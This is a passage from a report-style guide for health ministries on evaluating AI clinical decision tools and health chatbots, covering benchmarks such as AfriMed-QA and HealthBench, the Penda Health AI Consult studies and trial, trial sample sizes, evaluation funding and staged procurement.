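The clearest example of what a small test can catch comes from HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs WhatsApp chatbots on maternal health and vaccination. HelpMum made two models by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which means training it further on examples from one field. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) compared both with the original Llama model. Two Nigerian doctors rated the answers to 200 questions, 100 on maternal health and 100 on vaccination, and flagged serious problems.

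| | Pregnancy: original | Pregnancy: fine-tuned | Vaccination: original | Vaccination: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Serious problems flagged | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |
| Of which safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

Fine-tuning improved the pregnancy model but made the vaccination model worse. About two thirds of the vaccination model's safety concerns involved bad advice on keeping vaccines cold. Ajibade and colleagues suspect the training data. GPT-4o had produced about 89% of the vaccination examples from web pages, whereas clinicians had prepared about 32% of the pregnancy examples. The vaccination set was also only a quarter the size of the pregnancy set, so the study cannot separate the effect of the data's source from that of its size. Either way, a seller's statement that a model was trained on local data is no evidence that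 the model is better.

The average rating for vaccination fell by only 0.22 points, while safety concerns rose fivefold. The doctors' overall preference scores for the two vaccination models were nearly equal, at 4.16 and 4.14. A ministry that watched a demonstration and asked its doctors which product they liked would have missed the problem, and one that looked only at averages might have dismissed it. An evaluation should therefore report the number of dangerous answers separately and set a limit on it.

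The study has weaknesses that a ministry should not copy. GPT-4o and Claude wrote the questions, so the wording may be tidier than what Nigerian mothers would use. Both doctors work for HelpMum and are co-authors, although they did not know which model had produced each answer. Their ties to HelpMum make the bad result for its own vaccination model easier to trust than the good result for its pregnancy model.

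### Question sets to reuse

A ministry can save effort by borrowing some of its questions. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo et al., 2024) provides 15,275 questions in English, assembled with 621 contributors from 16 countries. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, about 1,200 ask for a short written answer, and 10,000 are questions that members of the public might ask. The multiple-choice questions are the easiest to use because a computer can mark them in minutes. They test medical knowledge across 32 specialties, and a product that does badly on them is unlikely to be safe. The published scores date from 2024, so they don't measure how current models perform.

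The question set has fairly serious limits for a ministry. Over 60% of the expert multiple-choice questions came from West Africa, and none of the set is in an African language. Only 5,444 questions come with a human answer, so most of the public's questions have no answer to mark a model against. Contributors also wrote those questions in response to prompts about imaginary patients. The models did relatively well on questions that mentioned African places, which matters to anyone writing local questions because adding Kampala to an exam question does not make it a test of Ugandan practice.

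HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to what a chatbot does. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation has its own rubric, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains the scoring. Each criterion is worth between -10 and +10 points, and an automated grader decides which criteria the answer meets. The points for those criteria are added up and divided by the total positive points available to give the score. Negative scores count as zero.

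Suppose a health worker describes heavy bleeding in late pregnancy. The rubric gives 10 points for immediate referral, 5 for asking about the blood pressure, 5 for advice on the journey and -8 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that does all four things gets 12 of the 20 possible points, or 0.60. This is higher than the score for an answer that only says to refer the woman at once, which gets 10 points, or 0.50. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese alternative, calls this kind of scoring "compensatory", because good points can make up for bad ones. A ministry can keep HealthBench's method, which makes graders' decisions specific and easy to check, and add a rule that an answer fails if it meets any criterion for dangerous advice.

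A benchmark's method is easier to reuse in another country than its content. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a chatbot for women in a poor community in Mumbai, on 330 HealthBench questions about sexual and reproductive health. It answered 244 and scored low, but reviewers found that many of its answers were correct for India. When asked about breastfeeding in public, the chatbot said that no Indian law forbids it and lost marks for not mentioning American law. It named rohu and katla as fish that are safe in pregnancy, while the rubric called for fish from American markets. It also gave the cost of a contraceptive coil in rupees, where the rubric called for dollars and US insurance.

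Some of the low scores look fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed and crying every day. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. Dey and colleagues object that the rubric called for naming antidepressants, which a chatbot in India should not be recommending. They have a point, but a ministry might still want a firmer and faster referral than the woman got. The two reviewers were co-authors, and the project was a partnership with the charity that built the chatbot. Local reviewers can excuse real faults as well as correct foreign assumptions, so they should not have a stake in the product.

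HealthBench and similar sets also contain few questions about diseases that are common in many clinics. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that malaria appeared in 0.21% of the questions in the health benchmarks it examined and tuberculosis in 0.13%. Malaria's share of the Rwandan health workers' questions was about a hundred times larger.

Translating an existing benchmark is not enough. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) used a machine translation of HealthBench for Japan and lists the lack of review by Japanese medical experts as a limitation. Clinicians did review the adaptation for a later Japanese version, *JHealthBench-L* (2026). A poorer ministry would probably do better to pick only 50 or 100 relevant conversations and have local nurses rewrite the rubrics for those.

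A seller may quote a result on HealthBench Professional, a later set for clinicians' questions that takes points off for long answers. *MDIA* (2026) gives the deduction as 0.0000294 for each character beyond 2,000, so an answer of 5,000 characters loses about 9 points out of 100. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026), the model's answers averaged about 4,400 characters, a length that loses about 7 points. A ministry should ask whether a quoted score is before or after the deduction.

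A ministry should also consider who wrote the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI released HealthBench Professional together with ChatGPT for Clinicians and said its own GPT-5.4 beat doctors on the benchmark. The result may well be right, but a buyer would not normally let one bidder write the test used to compare bids.

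### Software for running the test

Free software can send the questions to a product, then record and score the answers. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general tool for which the ministry supplies the questions, a connection to the product and a scoring rule. MedHELM, from Stanford University, is a collection of medical tests with the software to run them. The tests focus on work inside health systems, such as writing notes and supporting clinical decisions. Nigam Shah, who works on MedHELM, told Fierce Healthcare that HealthBench is "highly complementary" because it covers situations outside health systems.

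| Tool | What it measures or does | Licence | Main limit for a ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMed-QA | Medical knowledge, mostly through exam questions | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 (non-commercial) | English only, weighted towards West Africa |
| HealthBench | Quality of replies in health conversations | MIT | American assumptions in some rubrics |
| Inspect | Runs and records any test | MIT | Contains no local questions; needs a programmer |
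| MedHELM | Performance on tasks in health systems | Apache 2.0 for the software | Built around US hospital work; some data not public |

The MIT and Apache licences allow almost any use. AfriMed-QA's licence lets a ministry test with the questions and adapt them. Anyone who shares an adapted version must do so on the same terms, and companies need permission to use the questions commercially.

Both programs work most easily with a foundation model that accepts questions over the internet. A WhatsApp chatbot or an offline phone app may not let the programs connect this way, and testing only the underlying model would leave out the rest of the product. The tender could require each bidder to provide a test connection to the full product. If no test connection is available, two clerks can type a few hundred questions into a phone and paste the answers into a spreadsheet, which is slower but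 tests the product the ministry would be buying.

Someone in the country also has to be able to run the test again. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects. African teams often supplied the questions and language skills, while outside institutions controlled the computers, funding and access to models. Teams that designed a test without controlling those resources were at most partly independent. The risk for a ministry is that a donor's contractor runs the first test and leaves, and nobody can repeat it when the seller changes the model.

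### When the questions leak

The main technical objection to question sets is that published ones end up in training data. A model that has seen the questions and answers can do well on them and still fail on a new patient. *KGARevion* (2024) gave good reasons to think AfriMed-QA was safe from this, since its questions came from sources that were not online and the model under test was older than the dataset. Neither reason holds for models trained since. Olatunji and colleagues recommend the set for fine-tuning as well as testing, so a seller may have legitimately trained on it. A ministry should ask whether the seller did, and should treat a high score on any public set as a minimum requirement rather than a reason to buy.

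A ministry can meet this objection by keeping some questions private, as Rwanda has done. Rutunda and colleagues published the 524 questions they had selected for grading and gave the full collection to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which decides who may use it and on what terms. Nearly 4,900 questions with clinicians' answers therefore remain unpublished. Because the public questions were a random sample, Rwanda can also check for leakage by comparing a product's results on them with its results on a fresh sample of the private questions. If the product does much better on the public questions, its developer has probably trained on them.

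PATH advises teams to share their data openly so that others do not have to repeat the work. This conflicts with keeping test questions secret, but a ministry can publish its method and a sample of the questions and withhold the rest.

Even a private question set can become less reliable with use, because each test of an online product sends the questions to the seller's servers, where the company could store them and train on them. The contract or test agreement should forbid this, but a ministry will rarely be able to check. It is safer to use each batch of questions once and keep enough in reserve for retests after updates.

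### From single questions to conversations

The Rwandan and Kenyan studies both tested products on single questions, with one answer to each. Critics object that in a real consultation, a health worker starts with a vague complaint, asks questions, examines the patient and then asks more. A vignette gives the product facts that a competent clinician would have had to find. If a mother does not mention that her feverish child has had a fit, the product has to ask, and a single-question test can't show whether it would.

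The usual reply is to test over several turns. Some HealthBench conversations do have several turns, but the earlier ones are fixed and the product writes only the last reply. In a better test, a nurse gets a sheet of facts about an imaginary patient, opens with the complaint alone, and reveals each other fact only if the product asks for it. Graders then record whether the product asked about the danger signs and how many turns it took to recommend referral. This takes much more staff time per case, so a ministry might do it for 30 or 40 dangerous conditions and use single questions for the rest. Graders also need to take more care, because answer length seems to affect scores more in longer conversations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 0.68 points in two-turn conversations and 1.23 in six-turn ones.

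Ministries can also use recorded consultations to test a model on real visits without putting patients at risk from its advice. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study of 800 visits by Rwandan community health workers. The workers record the visit and treat the patient as usual. Afterwards GPT-4 reads an English translation of the transcript, without the worker's decision, and says whether to refer the patient. Doctors then judge both decisions without knowing which came from the model. The results can be used to check the team's assumption, based on the earlier question test, that health workers would be right about referral in roughly 73% of cases and that a good model might do 15 to 20 percentage points better.

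In this design, the model cannot get information directly from the patient, so it depends on what the health worker thought to ask. The plan also excludes patients who need emergency care, for good ethical reasons, so it cannot test whether a product would recognise the most severe cases. A ministry still has to rely on written or acted cases for that.

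## The case for requiring trials in clinics

Advocates of clinical trials accept that a ministry should test a product on local questions first, but they oppose buying it on the strength of that test. A correct answer helps a patient only if the clinician has entered the right facts, reads the advice and acts on it. Even then, the pharmacy must have the drug, the patient must take it, and the change in treatment must make a difference to the illness. A tool can also do harm that no question test would detect, for example by lengthening the queue or leading a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis. Advocates therefore argue that a comparison in working clinics is needed to show whether patients benefit.

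The comparison group is essential because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. In a large Kenyan trial, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients whose clinicians had no AI tool. A pilot without a comparison group could therefore find that 98% of its patients did well even if the product was useless.

That trial took place at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which has also hosted two other studies of the tool, AI Consult. AI Consult sends a clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the model's advice on the clinician's screen. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

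### Advice that clinicians did not use

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which a clinician had clicked the button. The tool did very well by the standards of a question test, since 99% of its answers agreed with local guidelines. Only 3.4% contained invented or inaccurate content, and some of those mistakes were specific to the local setting. The model misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

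Yet in 62% of the visits, the clinician changed nothing after reading the advice. In 362 visits, about a quarter, the clinician went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool. The reviewers also found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of those visits (58%), but by the study's count they acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

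That contrast is alarming, but it may partly reflect how the reviewers counted. When Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the 37 cases with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could be counted as following such advice without doing anything. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice. Even so, a ministry that had seen only the 99% figure would have expected far more from the tool than it delivered.

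### The 2025 study with OpenAI

Penda then rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The second version checks the notes each time a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician may open. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision.

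From January to April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). To count errors, they drew 5,666 visits at random and showed the notes to 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya. The doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5 using model examples. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

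After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests. They avoided a diagnostic error in one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14.

There are two reasons to treat the result with caution. First, doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement of only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. This makes the result less precise but does not favour either group. Second, ten authors worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County, and OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinded ratings protect the result to a fair degree, but Penda and OpenAI both had an interest in a good result.

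The improvement came after Penda began coaching clinicians. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance, and clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as the tool would have flagged colleagues working without it. Penda then appointed a respected clinician in each clinic to coach the others, and told every clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35-40% to 20%. *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (OpenAI, 2025) lists this "active deployment" as one of three reasons for the result. A ministry that buys the software without the coaching should not expect the same effect.

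Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer. The calls also showed that whether patients seek care elsewhere may be a poor measure of quality, since those prescribed an inappropriate drug were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those prescribed only appropriate ones (12.3%).

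Two of the patients died in cases that staff reported as safety concerns. Both deaths illustrate the argument for trials, because a question test would have marked the tool correct in each case. One patient was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, for whom the tool raised several red alerts that nobody could see. The other was an infant with low oxygen in the AI group. The tool recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible.

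### The 2026 trial

Four days after that study ended, a team that included three of its Penda authors began enrolling patients in a cluster-randomised trial of the second version. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it, and each patient was in the group of the clinician who treated them. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who used the tool for one patient might remember its advice when treating the next.

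The trial measured what happened to patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned them after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then judged whether each reported problem was a "treatment failure". The term covered a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

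| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, of which doctors rated 5,666 | 9,691 patients |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
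| Median length of visit | 16.4 minutes with the tool, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The trial was more independent than the earlier study, though not completely. PATH sponsored it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. But OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, and two authors held stock options in Penda.

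### Why the two results for treatment failure disagree

The main result looks contradictory because treatment failed for slightly more patients with the tool than without it, yet the odds ratio was below 1, which means the tool did better. News reports could therefore lead readers to opposite conclusions. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report from the broadcaster NPR, described a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant.

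The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. The odds were 102 divided by 4,591 with the tool and 94 divided by 4,560 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a raw odds ratio of 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians.

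Those differences matter because the random assignment left the groups very uneven across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic the figures were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker than at others, and those clinics happen to have more clinicians with the tool, the raw total will make the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

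| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 patients (3%) | 16 in 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

In this example, the tool prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic. It looks harmful in the combined figures because most of the patients it was used for came from the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

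Something similar probably happened at Penda. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Still, the adjustment was part of the trial's main analysis, so 0.77 is a better guide than the raw rates.

### What the trial can and cannot exclude

The range of 0.55 to 1.08 is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the set of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. At one end the tool cuts the odds of failure by 45%, and at the other it raises them by 8%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that this means five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

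The trial was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. That is an odds ratio of about 0.5, which lies outside the range, so the trial gives good grounds for ruling out a benefit that large. A reduction of a tenth or a fifth lies well inside the range, as does no effect, so the trial does not prove either that the tool helps patients or that it does nothing.

The result is also a little less solid than the number of patients suggests. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. They make up only 1% of all patients, but the result is based on 196 failures, so a few more among the missing patients could have shifted it.

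The reviewers found no serious event that the tool had caused. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized. The published summary describes the tool as safe, but Agweyu and colleagues warn in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, a trial with about 4,700 patients in the tool group would have a roughly 40% chance of including no such case. A network with Penda's 400,000 visits a year would have about 80 such cases a year.

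### Alerts, notes and costs

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Since clinicians ignored the advice in only 232 cases, they must have followed it at least partly in 484 or more of the 716 cases where their response was judged unjustified. A usage report showing that staff "act on" three quarters of the alerts could therefore miss much poor care.

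Reviewing only red alerts cannot reveal problems that the tool missed. The 2025 study is more informative because its doctors rated visits regardless of the final signal. They found a treatment error in 34% of the visits that ended with a green light for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended in red. Red signals do indicate a higher risk of error, but staff should not assume that green means the treatment is correct.

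In a sample of 2,000 visits, the clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times those of the other group, and the results for treatment plans and completeness were similar. The trial found no such improvement in particular clinical decisions. About three quarters of patients with a fever received antibiotics in both groups, and the groups did not clearly differ in their use of malaria drugs or their care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were very small. For example, only 59 patients received a malaria drug.

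After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was US$0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost US$0.04 per patient. This is encouraging, but it comes from an analysis the researchers added after the trial. The US$0.04 also excludes the cost of electronic records, integration, training and coaching. The saving may not reach whoever pays for the tool, because Penda's patients pay in cash or through insurance.

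### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

In March, three months before the trial's publication, Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, wrote about differing results from studies of AI Consult in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Okumu recalled how quickly the press and aid organisations took up the 2025 figures, and warned against "premature celebration". The trial has since given that warning more weight, but it conflicts with the 2025 study less than the headlines suggest. Both found better notes, and neither could show that patients were healthier. The headlines differ mainly because the main measure was errors in one study and patients' outcomes in the other.

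There are several plausible reasons for the gap between notes and health, and they have different implications for a buyer.

The notes may have improved more than the care did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) points out that reviewers who read notes afterwards cannot know what a clinician overlooked or chose not to write down. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. If the tool prompted a clinician to record a symptom they had already asked about, their score would improve although the patient received the same care. The trial's ratings of notes have the same weakness, but its phone calls to patients do not.

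Alternatively, the tool may have prevented real errors that seldom matter within two weeks. The 2025 figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits where the tool wasn't used, while treatment failed for about 2% of patients in the trial. Even if the doctors were strict, most of those errors cannot have led to a failure that anyone noticed within 14 days. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, told the University of Birmingham that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

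The comparison group may also have been unusually good. Some of its clinicians could have used the tool until a few days before the trial, and the 2025 study suggests that users learn from it, since first-pass red alerts in the AI group fell from 45% of visits to 35% over 11 weeks. Even before Penda adopted a language model, an older system of fixed rules and other quality work had raised its adherence to guidelines from the national level of about 40% to over 90%.

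This last explanation makes it hard to apply the result to public clinics. A rural dispensary has more errors to prevent, so the tool could help more there. But it may also have no laboratory, few drugs and a poor internet connection, so that staff cannot act on good advice. Nobody can tell from the Nairobi results which effect would matter more, and that is a strong argument for a trial in the ministry's own clinics.

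### How many patients a trial needs

The main practical objection is that few trials can be large enough to detect changes in serious outcomes. These outcomes are so rare in primary care that detecting even a modest change would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the Penda trial and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that the figure was about 139,000. Enrolling that many patients would take more than three years at the Penda trial's pace.

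Halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs, so the numbers in the table rise quickly. They come from a standard formula with the Penda trial's assumptions: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, 10% of patients lost to follow-up, and 50% more patients because those who see the same clinician tend to have similar results.

| Failure rate without the tool | Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed, both groups |
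|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | About 8,000 |
| 2% | 1.5% | About 36,000 |
| 2% | 1.8% | About 244,000 |
| 10% | 7.5% | About 7,000 |

A tool that gives good advice to already competent clinicians might produce roughly the benefit shown in the third row. No ministry is likely to run a trial of that size before a purchase. The objection is therefore right that requiring proof of better health before purchase would block nearly every product of this type, including useful ones.

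Rare but large benefits are especially hard to measure. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. After a yellow alert showed his fast heart rate, Njeri listened to his chest and heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. That alert may have changed the child's life, but it would barely change a count of treatment failures over 14 days. The trial also did not examine whether a tool could help a clinic see more patients, which Jonathan Chen of Stanford University considers the most exciting possibility.

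Advocates of trials have good replies, though each involves a compromise. The last row of the table shows one. If a trial enrols patients at higher risk, such as newborns or people with several chronic diseases, it can detect the same relative benefit with far fewer people, but the result then applies only to patients like those enrolled.

A trial can also measure something that is more common than treatment failure and that the tool affects more directly, such as whether patients with a negative malaria test still receive malaria drugs, or whether women with danger signs in pregnancy reach a hospital. The data should come from the laboratory, the pharmacy or the receiving hospital, so that more complete clinic notes are not mistaken for better care. This type of measure is probably the best choice for most ministries, provided that earlier research links it to better health.

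A third reply is that a buyer may not need proof of benefit. If a tool is cheap and staff want it, showing that it does not make care noticeably worse may be enough. The ministry would then have to state before the trial how much worse would be unacceptable, for example five extra failures per 1,000 patients. The Penda trial set no such limit in advance. Its range ended at one extra failure per 1,000, so it would have met a limit of five, but meeting a limit chosen after seeing the data is much weaker evidence.

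### Cost and delay

Critics also say that a trial costs far more than the product. At four cents a patient, running the model for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would cost about $16,000. A large evaluation can cost $3 million, enough to run the model there for more than 180 years. Critics might add that ministries issue printed guidelines to every clinic without first testing them in a trial.

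Printed guidelines are a weak comparison because experts have checked every line of them, while a model writes new advice for each patient. The price comparison is stronger, but it includes only the cheapest part of the product. In the 2025 study, the tool added more than three minutes to the median visit. With that delay, a clinician who sees patients back to back would treat about a fifth fewer people a day, which would cost a public clinic much more than four cents a patient. The trial found no such delay, so a ministry would need to measure this in its own clinics. It can do that in a few weeks with a comparison group, without spending $3 million.

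Requiring a trial can delay procurement by much less than the time it takes to publish the results in a journal. PATH (2025) announced the Penda trial in March 2025, and a journal accepted the results in June 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the version tested. Enrolment took only 12 weeks, and most of the remaining time went on analysis, writing and review. A ministry that hosts a trial can require a report as soon as the analysis is complete.

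A trial also provides supervision that an ordinary pilot often lacks. An independent board reviewed safety at Penda after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. This oversight mattered because Kenya's medical-device regulator had decided the tool was outside its remit.

A ministry can examine AI Consult cheaply before committing to a trial. The instructions given to the model are public, and Penda and its software supplier offer outside parties a working demonstration copy for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month, subject to an agreement. The ministry could test this copy on local questions and might rule the tool out without paying for a trial.

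### Money for trials

Outside funders can pay much of the cost of trials. For example, Wellcome and two other foundations fund Evidence for AI in Health, a programme run by two research organisations, J-PAL and the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi. Wellcome's *EVAH* puts the programme's budget at US$60 million over three years and promises free access to all findings. The funders launched it in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa*.

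EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers two kinds of grant, and each applicant must choose one.

| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the tool | Ready to use, but early in deployment | Mature and ready for use at scale |
| Main questions | Does it fit the work of the clinic? Do staff use and trust it? Is it safe? | Does it improve decisions, health or the running of the health system? |
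| Maximum grant | US$1 million | US$3 million |
| Duration | 3 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months |

Government agencies, companies, charities and universities may apply for the funding. The lead organisation and the head of the project must be based in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, and at least 80% of the money must go to organisations there. Every team needs a partner that delivers care, such as a health ministry or public clinic, and evidence that the tool performed accurately in earlier tests. Local question tests can therefore help a ministry qualify.

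The programme excludes tools that patients use directly, as well as chatbots with no link to health workers' routines. A WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women would therefore not normally qualify. The grants do not cover product development, and they pay for deployment only as far as the evaluation requires.

Even $3 million is too little to solve the problem of sample size. A single trial of 139,000 patients would have less than $22 per patient for enrolment, phone calls and medical review, and would leave nothing for other work. A trial that large would have to take its outcomes from records clinics already keep. Alternatively, the $3 million could fund at most 20 grants at the Pathway B maximum, which is few for three regions and many kinds of tool.

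The first call closed on 1 April 2026. EVAH expected to tell applicants in June whether they had advanced to a funder's final checks, which come before any award. The programme does not appear to have announced any grants since, and J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative* page lists none. If the first Pathway B studies begin in early 2027, their final results will arrive between early 2028 and early 2029. A ministry that already has an offer will probably have to decide before then. It could still volunteer its clinics as a site for one of the studies, which would give it a say in what the researchers measure and early access to the results.

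## The case for buying in stages and monitoring use

A ministry could buy a product for a few clinics before trial results are available, monitor how it performs there, and pay for more clinics only if the results are good. Advocates argue that waiting also leads to deaths where patients would otherwise get no advice. They add that many faults appear only in use, because they come from slow servers, incomplete records or the way people phrase questions at home. Abrol and colleagues take a similar view of timing, recommending that funders match the evidence they require to a product's stage of development and avoid asking for impact evaluations too early.

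### The cost of delay

*The Risk of Standing Still* (Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument. It was written for the Tony Blair Institute, which advocates AI adoption and advises governments on it. The institute has worked on health projects with governments in 26 countries, according to Harvard and colleagues, and helped Rwanda write its first national policy on AI in health.

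Agarwal and colleagues argue that governments examine the harm a new tool might do but treat waiting as safe. Yet about 8 million people a year die in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, good care could treat. Voters may blame a minister for a death caused by a new tool, but seldom for one it might have prevented. While governments wait, patients and clinicians still use AI, turning to consumer chatbots that nobody supervises. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each product with the care people get now, which may be no care at all. They want independent regulators to rely less on approval before launch and more on monitoring afterwards. They also warn against choosing only the safest tools, because riskier ones often have the largest potential benefits.

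The comparison with current care is sensible. But the figure of 8 million deaths measures how bad care is, and is little help in estimating how many deaths a particular product would prevent. A woman whom a chatbot sends to hospital still needs transport, and the hospital needs blood. Some of the paper's evidence is also far removed from the conditions in a rural clinic. It includes a sepsis alarm in San Diego and a mental-health chatbot with 14 million users, a figure for which the paper cites the chatbot's own website.

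Delaying a product can cause harm or prevent it, and before launch the ministry doesn't know which. Suppose a chatbot would serve 100,000 women a year, prevent 20 serious complications and cause five by wrongly reassuring someone. A six-month delay would then lead to seven or eight more complications. If the chatbot instead prevented five and caused 20, the same delay would lead to seven or eight fewer.

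Starting with 5,000 women would keep the expected harm in the bad case below one complication in six months, but it would also give up 95% of the benefit in the good case. Because buying in stages delays that benefit, the ministry has to learn something from the early stages. The chatbot would probably prevent or cause at most one or two complications among 5,000 women in six months, which is too few to learn from. The ministry therefore has to measure something more common that occurs earlier, such as how often the chatbot fails to recognise a danger sign.

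### From reminders to 15,000 questions a day

The longest-running example is PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers from Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit. It began without AI. *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions* traces it to a checklist that community health workers went through with women after birth, which Jacaranda moved to text messages because there were too few staff for home visits. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) traces it to appointment reminders. Women replied asking whether avocados were safe to eat or whether swelling was normal, and Jacaranda hired nurses to answer.

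The service was soon receiving more than 1,000 messages a day, according to IDRC, a Canadian development agency that helped fund it. In 2019 Jacaranda added software that sorted messages by urgency and sent prewritten replies. In 2024 it added UlizaLlama, a language model trained for Swahili. Jacaranda more recently described a model based on Google's Gemma in MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, so the service has since changed its underlying model at least once. By September 2026 the service was receiving about 15,000 questions a day.

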